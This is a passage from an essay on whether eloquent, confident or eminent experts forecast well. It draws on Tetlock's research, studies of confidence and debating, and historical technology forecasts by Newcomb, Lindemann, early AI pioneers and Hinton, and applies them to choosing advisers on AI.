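Tetlock's book also reports that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. This may be because producers choose guests who tell a clear, dramatic story, or because fame makes people bolder. Either way, a minister who picks advisers by how often they appear on television could get worse forecasts than one who picks at random from the same profession.

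Prominent commentators also have little reason to let anyone score their forecasts, as Gardner and Tetlock explain in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). A bad score would damage a famous pundit's reputation, and even a fairly good one would disappoint, because it probably wouldn't be much better than what the pundit's own readers could get. Pundits are safest when they sound bold but stay too vague for anyone to check.

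Tetlock described the finding that matters most for AI in an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. When experts who dislike ambiguity predict the distant future, he said, knowing more makes their forecasts worse, because they use their knowledge selectively to justify more and more extreme predictions. If the same is true of forecasts about AI, even a well-read person who has spent twenty years developing a single theory of how it will turn out may be a poor guide.

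### Objections and replies

The economist Bryan Caplan admires the book but thinks it is unfair to experts. In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimpanzee. Tetlock avoided questions that experts would consider dumb, on which they would have beaten random guessing most easily. He also divided the possible answers into reasonable ranges, so a random guess was never absurd, whereas a chimpanzee that had to come up with its own figure for economic growth might have said 40%.

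In *Tackling Tetlock*, an earlier post on Bet On It, Caplan concludes that experts are overconfident on questions where they have not reached a consensus, but that this overconfidence is no reason to doubt what they agree on. He also notes that in the one major comparison with laypeople, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, and worse than chance. Anyone who uses Tetlock's book to argue that the public should ignore experts has therefore misread it.

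Caplan is right that the chimpanzee comparison depends on the choice of questions. The comparison between foxes and hedgehogs depends on it much less, since both groups faced the same sort of question. A minister also seldom needs advice on questions all experts agree on. The AI questions on which she hears conflicting forecasts are contested, like Tetlock's.

John Cochrane, another economist, defended the hedgehogs by suggesting that their strength lies in understanding causes, which would show up in conditional forecasts but not in the plain forecasts Tetlock collected. Gardner and Tetlock agreed that this should be tested but thought a test would be hard to arrange. If a government adopts something close to the policy in question and the predicted result does not follow, the forecaster can always say it wasn't quite the policy she meant. Tetlock's experts often made excuses of this kind.

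They also gave two reasons for doubting Cochrane. First, there was almost no evidence that experts were better or worse at predicting policy changes than at predicting their results, so unforeseen policies were unlikely to explain the hedgehogs' failures. Second, people judge probabilities less accurately as a story gets more detailed. For example, forecasters often think a dam collapse that drowns many people in California is more likely than many people drowning there for any reason, which is impossible because the second includes the first.

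The second reason is weaker. The dam example is about the chance that two things will both happen, whereas Cochrane's hedgehogs claim to know the chance of one thing *given* another. Someone could be poor at estimating the first and good at estimating the second, so Cochrane's hypothesis is still open.

Gardner and Tetlock think there is a better defence of hedgehogs. Because hedgehogs make extreme forecasts, one of them has usually predicted any given surprise, but they also raise many false alarms. Suppose there are ten possible upheavals and one of them happens. A hedgehog who gave each a 60% chance can claim she predicted it, but her average Brier score is 0.68. A fox who gave each 10% called none of them likely and scores 0.18.

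Some people would accept nine false alarms for one real warning, especially if the danger is a catastrophe. Gardner and Tetlock call this a value judgement. But the fox's forecasts can justify precautions too. If a catastrophe would cost more than ten times as much as preventing it, a 10% chance is enough to act on, so the minister can be cautious without believing the hedgehog's 60%.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita was not surprised by the experts' results. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he describes expertise as an unusual accumulation of facts about a subject, without a reliable way to turn them into predictions. He uses game theory and information from area specialists to build models that predict what decision-makers will do, and he argues that some models of this kind have outperformed both experts and rival models. Gardner and Tetlock replied that a neutral referee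 should test his method against the average of the same specialists' forecasts. Beating 80% of the individual specialists would not be enough, because a simple average often does that too.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People may keep listening to confident experts, even if they are often less accurate, because they prefer confident advice. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, reported that there were 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

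Suppose two advisers favour the same stocks, and 65% of those stocks go up. One adviser says 65% every time and has an average Brier score of about 0.46. The other says 90% every time and scores 0.58, which is worse than the 0.5 she would get by saying 50% every time. Both are right equally often, so the second adviser scores worse only because she is overconfident. Yet in the third experiment, students thought more confident advisers knew more and had been right more often. Price and Stone call this shortcut the confidence heuristic.

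Trusting the more confident person is often a sensible shortcut. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* with pairs of people who earned money by agreeing on the right answer. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One member of each pair had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, but neither could see the other's picture. The person with the good likeness was usually more confident and tended to persuade the other. In a later experiment, the shortcut worked about as well by instant message as face to face, which suggests that words mattered more than tone of voice or gestures. People with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first.

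The shortcut of trusting confident speakers works only when the speaker and listener want the same thing and the speaker's confidence depends on how much she knows. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says confidently that a car will last five more years. The dealer knows more than the customer, but the customer would be foolish to rely on his confidence.

Forecasts about AI can fail both conditions. Heads of AI companies need investors to believe in rapid progress, and campaigners need donors to believe in danger, although either may be sincere and correct. Choosing the most confident speaker may also mean choosing someone who knows less. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* says that on complex issues such as climate change, experts may be reluctant to sound certain while people with a superficial understanding feel sure.

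Confidence impresses some people more than others. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. Enjoying hard thinking may not make people warier of confidence, though. In Price and Stone's third experiment, the students who enjoyed it seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more than the others did.

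Listeners also change their minds when they find out that a confident speaker was wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie gave people testimony from confident and unconfident witnesses. The British Psychological Society describes one of the two experiments, which involved a car accident. People believed the confident witness more at first, but they believed the unconfident one more after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People trusted witnesses who were sure when they were right and unsure when they were wrong.

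So people can judge calibration sensibly when they have evidence of it, but they seldom have any for long-range forecasts about AI. A commentator who says that AI will transform society "sooner than people think" will never be caught in a mistake like the witness's. Her listeners have only her confidence to go on and will probably give her the benefit of the doubt.

### What arguing does to the arguer

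Experienced debaters are probably the closest thing to a group selected for eloquence. At most university tournaments, the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this random assignment to test whether arguing for a position makes people believe it. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online, with 19 motions in total.

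The debaters learned their motion and side, prepared for 15 minutes, and just before speaking filled in a survey in which they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, this helped one side's case. The debaters could win money for accurate answers, so they had no financial reason to misreport their beliefs.

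Before they knew their sides, the two groups of debaters held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion rated facts that supported it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. So debaters moved an average of about 3.6 points towards the side they had drawn. Those arguing for the motion also rated their side about 6 points more likely to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms.

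An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not clearly narrow the gap on facts, which was about 5 points afterwards, or the gap on which side would win, which was about 8. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The debaters had listened, since they could list more arguments for the other side than before. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference either. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again at the end of the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap remained.

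These are modest effects, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and much smaller than those in most laboratory studies. But the gap on facts was larger than the one between debaters whose politics suited the motion and debaters whose politics did not, which was 4.6 points. (Most of the debaters leaned left, so the political gap would probably be larger among the general public.)

The gap on facts was 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 points among more experienced ones. Experience made no difference to the gap on which side would win. Skill in debate therefore does not seem to worsen the bias that came from having a side to defend, and may even protect against some of it.

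The prize money also gives a rough idea of how accurate the debaters were. The chance of winning it depended on the squared error of each answer, and someone who answered 50% to every question would have won 75% of the time. At the online tournaments, the debaters had about a 65% chance of winning the prize money on average, and the adjudicators, who had no side to defend, had a 69% chance. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time. The questions were about obscure statistics that nobody had time to look up, so this is evidence of overconfidence about facts, not of poor forecasting. There was also no comparison group of people who don't debate.

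There was also weak evidence that judges gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to suit the side they drew. If the effect is real, audiences may be responding to sincerity. But being randomly assigned a side can lead a debater to sincerely believe in it in 15 minutes, so her sincerity is very little evidence that she is right.

People who argue about AI in public choose their side, and many have defended it for years in books, interviews and grant applications. It is impossible to tell how much of their certainty comes from the evidence and how much from arguing. Forecasting seems to have the opposite effect from debating. According to Harford, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce participants' political polarisation. Making scored predictions as well as speeches gives an adviser at least some protection against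 talking herself into a position.

### How accurate forecasters write

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, came closest to testing whether people can recognise good forecasters by how they express themselves. They studied about 55,000 written explanations by 2,284 people, covering 441 yes-or-no questions on Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can forecast world events and give their reasons. They ranked these people by Brier score, adjusted for each question's difficulty, and compared the writing of the best 500 with that of the worst 500.

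| Feature of the writing | Best 500 compared with worst 500 |
| --- | --- |
| Length | Longer (69 words and punctuation marks on average, against 47) |
| Readability | Harder to read |
| Emotion | More neutral |
| Uncertainty | More uncertain and tentative statements |
| Sources | More quotations from outside sources |
| Numbers | More |
| Time | More about the past, less about the present and future |

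Good forecasters more often used phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" and began sentences with "however", while bad forecasters more often used phrases such as "it will be", "there will be" and "will continue to". Tetlock found much the same contrast between foxes and hedgehogs, though he studied different people and used a different method.

Few of these features make writing persuasive in the usual sense. A speaker trying to win over an audience would probably be brief and simple, appeal to the emotions and sound certain about the future. The accurate forecasters tended to do the reverse. But quoting sources and giving numbers can also persuade people, and the researchers didn't ask readers which explanations they found convincing.

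Zong and colleagues also trained computer models to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their text alone. The models were right about 70% of the time when comparing the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst, where guessing would be right half the time. With 1,000 people in each group, which is nearly everyone, the best model was right 65% of the time. If skill follows a bell curve, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4. This is strong for the field and well above the figures for intelligence in the two large tournaments.

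The method also works with only the first explanation each person wrote. The researchers had the models use these explanations to rank people they had not seen before, and between 64 and 67 of the 100 ranked highest turned out to be in the better half of forecasters. When people were ranked by the score of their first forecast instead, 62 of the top 100 were in the better half, but that ranking required waiting for the outcome.

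These results warrant some caution, partly because longer explanations with more sources may only show that a forecaster spent more time on the question. Time spent was also associated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The researchers had no information on the forecasters' experience, and they warn against using the models for decisions that affect people's careers. The signs would also be easy to fake, since ambitious advisers would say "however" more often if ministers started to prefer advisers who used the word.

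A second part of the study complicates the advice to prefer uncertain language. In about 16,000 notes by 19 financial analysts predicting companies' earnings, the researchers compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts with the same analyst's less accurate ones. The more accurate forecasts tended to be worded with less uncertainty. Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters express more uncertainty overall, but that each person is more often right when she is more certain. If so, the minister can learn much more from noticing when a usually cautious adviser sounds sure than from comparing how sure two different advisers sound.

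### Whether numerate people reason for their own side

A clever adviser might also use her ability to defend what she already believes. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic reported evidence of this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave people a small table of results from a made-up study and asked what it showed. Some read that the study was about a skin cream, and others that it was about a ban on carrying guns.

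The table was hard to read correctly. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version with invented figures, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them (223 of 298), compared with 84% of the cities without it (107 of 128). Many people instead see that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

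Numerate people did much better than others on the skin cream version. On the gun version, they did better only if the right answer suited their politics, so the people who were best with numbers disagreed most along political lines about what the table showed. If this held for AI, choosing advisers for their mathematical ability could mean choosing the people best at explaining away awkward evidence.

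Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that replicated it, six that did not and three with mixed results. Kahan and Peters had argued that the samples in such failed replications were too small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original study. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that the sample would be suitable. They tested gun control and four other divisive subjects, using the same numbers in the table.

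People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, which shows political bias. But numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the original study's subject, bias was actually greater among the less numerate, though this could have been chance. Given the size and quality of its sample, this study should count for more than the original.

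Numeracy did not remove the bias either. More numerate people made fewer mistakes, but on average they still did better when the answer suited them. A more recent study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, similarly reports that people with higher numeracy were less biased overall, but that numeracy did not change how strongly their attitudes swayed them in one direction.

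An adviser who is good with numbers is therefore more likely to read a table about AI and jobs correctly, and no more likely than others to distort it, though her politics may still affect how she reads it. The experiments tested arithmetic on a table with a right answer, so they don't settle Tetlock's point that knowledge makes some experts more extreme, which was about subject knowledge and long-range forecasts. None of the experiments studied people with exceptional mathematical talent.

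### Eloquence and forecasts about AI

Nobody appears to have compared people's eloquence with the accuracy of their forecasts about AI. The nearest evidence suggests that people who sound more certain tend to forecast less accurately, and that defending a side distorts the speaker's own beliefs. But certainty and partisanship are only parts of eloquence. Someone may explain difficult things clearly because she understands them, and that kind of eloquence could well go with better forecasts.

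Researchers could fairly easily test whether eloquent people forecast AI more accurately. Zong and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Schwartz and others gave people forecasters' written reasons as tips and measured whether the tips persuaded them to change their predictions. A similar study could ask several hundred people to forecast the same AI questions and record a short talk defending their answers. Listeners would rate the talks before anyone knew the outcomes, and the researchers would later compare the ratings with the speakers' Brier scores. To avoid range restriction, they would need to include poor speakers, not just people recruited from conference stages and podcasts.

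## Eminent scientists on machines not yet built: flight, bombing and early AI

The tournaments could not measure exceptional talent, but there is some historical evidence about it, because many eminent scientists have published forecasts about technology that did not yet exist. These cases can show how someone who calculates correctly still arrives at a wrong forecast, but not how often such people are right, because writers mostly retell the spectacular failures.

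### Simon Newcomb on flying machines

Simon Newcomb was one of the most eminent American scientists of the nineteenth century. Astronomers around the world relied on his tables of the planets' motions, and he served as president of the American Mathematical Society. In his 1901 McClure's Magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he argued that a flying machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force".

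Newcomb made the case again in October 1903 in The Independent, a New York weekly. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had just tried to launch a piloted flying machine, which fell into the Potomac. The chapter on flying machines in Newcomb's 1906 essay collection, *Side-lights on Astronomy*, comes mainly from The Independent and partly from McClure's, according to the book's preface.

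The chapter, reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, contains his main argument. Suppose someone builds a flying machine and then another twice as long, wide and thick. The larger machine weighs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much but has only 2 × 2 = 4 times the wing area. If each square foot of wing supports the same weight as before, the larger machine can lift only four times as much.

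Newcomb imagined a watchmaker building a tiny flying machine that could carry a button around a room. If the machine weighs 1 gram and can just lift a 2-gram button, its wings support 3 grams. At twice the size, the wings support 12 grams and the machine weighs 8, which leaves 4 grams for two buttons. At three times the size, the wings support 27 grams and the machine weighs 27, so it can't carry anything. Newcomb saw the same limit in nature, where the condor weighs much less than a man and is said to struggle to fly after a large meal.

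The geometry is correct, and engineers still use it. Newcomb concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and power could make a practical machine for flying people long distances, and he thought he had demonstrated this about as completely as any physical fact could be. Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the article came out. The longest covered only 852 feet, which hardly contradicts a claim about long distances. But Wilbur flew 24 miles in October 1905, and the book still contained the claim the following year.

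The argument assumes that each square foot of wing supports the same weight on both machines. But a wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so the larger machine can support twice the weight per square foot by flying about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed increases lift, because he wrote that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second.

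But flying faster takes more power. The power a machine needs is roughly proportional to its weight times its speed, so the larger one needs about 8 × 1.4 = 11 times the power from an engine that is 8 times as heavy. The scaling argument therefore depends on how much power engineers can get from each pound of engine, which cannot be worked out from geometry.

Newcomb considered steam and electricity, but the petrol engine made flight practical. The Wrights used one that their mechanic, Charles Taylor, had built. It weighed under 200 pounds and gave about 12 horsepower. Langley's machine, whose failure prompted Newcomb's article, already had a far better petrol engine, which gave about 52 horsepower and weighed some 200 pounds including its cooling water.

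Newcomb was also wrong about materials. In 1901 he asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wrights instead stretched cotton cloth over wooden ribs and braced one wing above another with wires. Cloth need not be thicker on a larger wing, so the weight of their wings did not have to grow with the cube of their size. When the inventor Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a change of design could evade Newcomb's law, Newcomb agreed that it applied only to machines built on the same model. He then joked about harnessing enough hummingbirds to carry passengers, and by the end of the chapter he had dropped the qualification.

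Landing also seemed hopeless to Newcomb, because a machine that stopped in the air would fall "a dead mass". By 1903 Otto Lilienthal in Germany and the Wrights had landed gliders safely many hundreds of times. The Wrights had spent most of their effort on controlling a machine in the air, a problem Newcomb barely discussed.

Newcomb had some good ideas too. He thought two sets of blades turning in opposite directions might be the most promising design for a flying machine, and helicopters of that kind now exist. He expected that a very large airship could travel much faster than an ocean liner, and German airships did so in the 1930s. Neither essay contains the blunter remark often attributed to him, that heavier-than-air flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

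He suggested that flight might belong with ancient problems such as squaring the circle and trisecting an angle, which mathematicians had proved impossible, and this comparison helps explain his mistake. Those proofs apply only to someone using compasses and an unmarked straightedge. With a marked ruler, anyone can trisect an angle. Engineers don't have to keep to a fixed set of tools either, so a proof that flight is impossible with a certain engine, material and shape mainly helps them identify what to change.

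Besides his geometric argument, Newcomb appealed to a base rate. He argued that people had almost never solved a problem that had defeated their predecessors without first discovering an agency that those predecessors had no conception of. The petrol engine arguably fits this rule, but he failed to notice that the necessary invention had already been made.

### Frederick Lindemann on bombing German cities

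The physicist Frederick Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, was Winston Churchill's scientific adviser during the Second World War. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), which catalogued his papers, he and his staff used numbers to question accepted views, such as those on the size of the German air force and the accuracy of British bombing. In 1941 he had a civil servant, David Butt, examine photographs that bombers had taken during night raids. He was right about accuracy, as only about a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

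On 30 March 1942, Lindemann (Lord Cherwell) sent Churchill a short estimate of what bombing German towns could achieve by the middle of 1943. His method, a chain of multiplications, is in the Air Ministry files as *Estimation of bombing effect* (1942).

| Step | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Raids per bomber before it was lost | About 14 |
| Bombs carried on each raid | About 3 tons |
| Bombs dropped by each bomber in its lifetime | About 40 tons |
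| People made homeless per ton dropped on a built-up area | 100 to 200 |
| People each bomber could make homeless | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Bombers due from the factories by mid-1943 | About 10,000 |
| Share of the bombs assumed to fall on built-up areas | Half |
| People made homeless | 20 to 40 million |

Lindemann concluded that bombing could drive most of the about 22 million people in Germany's 58 largest towns from their homes. He thought there was little doubt that this would break the spirit of the German people.

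Archibald Sinclair, the minister responsible for the air force, called the calculation "simple, clear and convincing" in his minute to Churchill of 6 April 1942, though he added conditions that bomber production would have to meet. Baker, a colleague at the Air Ministry, had already compared it with figures from Arthur Tedder, a senior air force commander. In his minute to Norman Bottomley of 2 April 1942, Baker reported only slight differences between the two and agreed that 250,000 tons of bombs would be enough to do decisive damage to Germany.

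The chemist Henry Tizard, who had led the committee that developed Britain's radar defences, was less impressed. In a minute to Cherwell of 20 April 1942, he wrote that he thought the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who later won a Nobel Prize, also checked the figures. C. P. Snow, the novelist and former government scientist who made the quarrel famous, reported that Tizard thought the estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high and Blackett thought it was six times too high. Snow added that the survey after the war showed it had been ten times too high.

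The arithmetic was right, but each input was uncertain, and the errors multiplied. If five inputs are each 43% too high, their product is about six times the true value (1.43⁵ ≈ 6). According to Blackett, the main mistake was to assume that every bomber delivered during the period would drop its lifetime's load of bombs before the period ended. A bomber that left the factory in June 1943 could not have flown 14 raids by the end of that month. Lindemann's figures also implied that about 200,000 tons of bombs would fall on the towns alone within 15 months, but the British bomber force dropped only about 45,000 tons on all its targets in 1942.

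Cherwell argued in his reply to Tizard of 22 April 1942 that an intensive campaign would be catastrophic for Germany even on Tizard's low figures. The campaign eventually became much larger than either man's figures for 1943. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, carried out at the end of the war, estimated that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless and killed about 300,000 civilians. It found that the raids had badly depressed morale but that most people had kept working.

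When Lindemann wrote his estimate, a survey that could have warned him about morale was still unfinished. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who studied the effects of bombs, was helping to run the survey, which covered the raids on Birmingham and Hull. He had also prepared figures for Lindemann on casualties, bomb tonnage and housing density, which Butt asked him about in a letter of 24 February 1942. In his estimate, Lindemann cited the experience of both cities and said that Hull had shown signs of strain. The survey, completed a week or so later, found no evidence of panic in either city.

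Snow told the story in lectures at Harvard in 1960 as a warning against governments relying on a single scientist. His critics, who included Lindemann's former student R. V. Jones, thought he had made Tizard too much of a hero. The air force had received orders to attack German towns in February 1942, before Lindemann's estimate, so the estimate supported an existing policy. Tizard's letter to Sinclair of 20 April 1942 also partly supports the critics. In it, Tizard does not disagree with the bombing policy, but says it can succeed only on a much larger scale. The two men disagreed about quantities, and Tizard's figures were closer to the truth.

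Lindemann was also wrong about the German rocket. When intelligence reports of a long-range rocket reached London in 1943, British specialists assumed that it would burn solid fuel, like their own. A solid-fuel rocket with enough range would have been enormous, so Lindemann suspected that the reports were a hoax to distract from something else. But German engineers had developed an engine that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Their V-2 weighed about 13 tons, and the first one hit London in September 1944. Lindemann's objection, like Newcomb's, was sound for one kind of engine but did not apply to another. He did think that pilotless aircraft were a more likely threat, and they reached London three months before the rockets.

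Lindemann, Tizard and Blackett were all able scientists, so Churchill could not have used scientific ability to decide which of them to believe. Tizard's judgment was not always better than Lindemann's. In June 1940 Tizard doubted that German bombers were using radio beams to find their targets, while Lindemann and Jones correctly thought they were.

### The founders of computing and AI

Unlike Newcomb, an astronomer writing about engineering, the founders of computer science and AI made forecasts about their own field. Alan Turing made his in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century, wrote *Can We Survive Technology?* for *Fortune* in 1955. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped to write one of the first AI programs, published four predictions in *Operations Research* in 1958. Simon made another in *The Shape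 of Automation* (1965). I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, made forecasts in 1965, and Marvin Minsky, a mathematician by training who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, did so in 1967.

| Forecaster | Claim | Date set | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing (1950) | Computers will fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation | About 2000 | Language models did so in about 2023 |
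| Von Neumann (1955) | Energy may become free, and people will intervene in the weather and climate on a huge scale | A few decades | Neither happened |
| Simon and Newell (1958) | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell (1958) | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1968 | A program settled a 60-year-old problem in algebra in 1996, and more important results came in the 2020s |
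| Simon and Newell (1958) | A computer will write music that critics value | 1968 | Arguably from the 1990s |
| Simon and Newell (1958) | Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or statements about them | 1968 | Did not happen, though psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing |
| Simon (1965) | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1985 | Not yet true in 2026 |
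| Good (1965) | A machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity will probably exist | 2000 | Not yet true in 2026 |
| Minsky (1967) | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved | Within a generation, so perhaps the 1990s | Far from true in the 1990s, much closer in 2026 |

Most of these forecasts were right about the direction of progress but wrong about its speed. Turing's date was more than twenty years too early, and Simon and Newell's date for chess was 29 years too early. Critics who said that machines would never do such things look more wrong every year. But a minister who planned schools around Simon's 1965 forecast would have prepared children for a labour market that still had not arrived when they were in their sixties.

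Turing's forecast shows that someone can predict one part of a technology well and still get the date wrong. He thought a computer would need a memory of about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and many home computers had that much by 2000, but it wasn't enough. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up nearly 3 trillion bits at the usual precision, almost 3,000 times Turing's figure. In a study that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2024, its successor GPT-4 persuaded people that it was human in 54% of five-minute conversations. Turing was more cautious in a BBC discussion in 1952, when he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in such a test with no questions barred.

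Simon and Newell hoped programs would play chess as people do, by using rules of thumb to consider only a few promising moves. They knew that examining every possibility was impractical. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side gives 35⁸, or more than 2 trillion, possible sequences. IBM's computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined rules for evaluating positions with special chips that let it search about 200 million positions a second. The date of a computer's victory therefore depended heavily on progress in chip-making, which Simon and Newell's theory of problem-solving could not predict.

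Von Neumann's mistakes had different causes. He reasoned that nuclear power would make energy almost free, but fuel is only a small part of a nuclear power station's cost, and building the stations safely turned out to be expensive. He had led the first project to forecast weather by computer, and he expected that predicting the weather would make it possible to control it. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that in some simple equations for moving air, tiny differences grow until they ruin any long forecast. But von Neumann's essay also contained a good warning that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

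Some of these forecasts look better when read in full. Simon distinguished what machines could do from what would be economical. He expected people to keep an advantage in jobs in rough and varied surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on meeting people. That prediction has held up much better than his date. Good wrote only that his machine was "more probable than not", which might mean 60%. If so, his Brier score was 0.72, compared with 2 for someone who was certain. Minsky is often quoted as telling Life magazine in 1970 that he expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

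### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most AI researchers considered them a dead end. Neural networks are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, and his work on them won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than people within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, remembers how confident Hinton sounded. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton,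 and neither objected.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that US government statisticians expect employment in the field to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all jobs.

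Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. This popular piece of evidence is weaker because Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the images, not the technicians who operate the scanners.

Gans usefully separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was bad. Training as a radiologist in the United States takes five or six years after medical school, so anyone who decided against it in 2016 would have missed the chance to start work in about 2022, during a shortage. A government that had closed its training places would have made the shortage worse.

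The prediction that AI would read scans better than people is harder to score. It was wrong about the first five years. According to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026), by 2026 AI systems could detect abnormalities, measure tumours, sort urgent scans from routine ones and in some cases draft a preliminary interpretation. Job numbers do not show whether these systems read scans better than doctors, because the American public insurance programmes pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one. Hospitals would therefore need radiologists even if the software were perfect.

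Hinton now says that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he remains confident about the direction but admits he overestimated the speed, and that he says AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. Even a correct forecast about image analysis would not have justified his advice, because radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Cheaper and faster imaging has also increased demand, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anyone, but the number of radiologists a country needs also depends on insurance rules, legal liability and an ageing population.

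### Counting all the predictions

A sceptic could fairly object that these failures are hand-picked. One could also list eminent scientists who were right, such as Turing on computer memory or Hinton on neural networks. A better test is to collect every prediction of a certain kind and count how many were right.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines predictions of when AI would match human abilities. It uses a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year and labelled its source as an expert, such as an AI researcher or software developer, or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

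The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. They found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the person's expected lifetime.

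This is good evidence that experts' dates for human-level AI were unreliable, since predictions so far apart cannot all be nearly right. It is weaker evidence that experts are no better than anyone else. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction that had come due was wrong, and any accurate ones had not yet come due. Two groups can also favour the same range of dates for different reasons. Armstrong and Sotala say that mathematicians, physicists and chief executives will generally be no more accurate about AI than other people, however brilliant they are in their own field. They base this on Kahneman's work on expert judgement, because their own data included no separate test of mathematicians.

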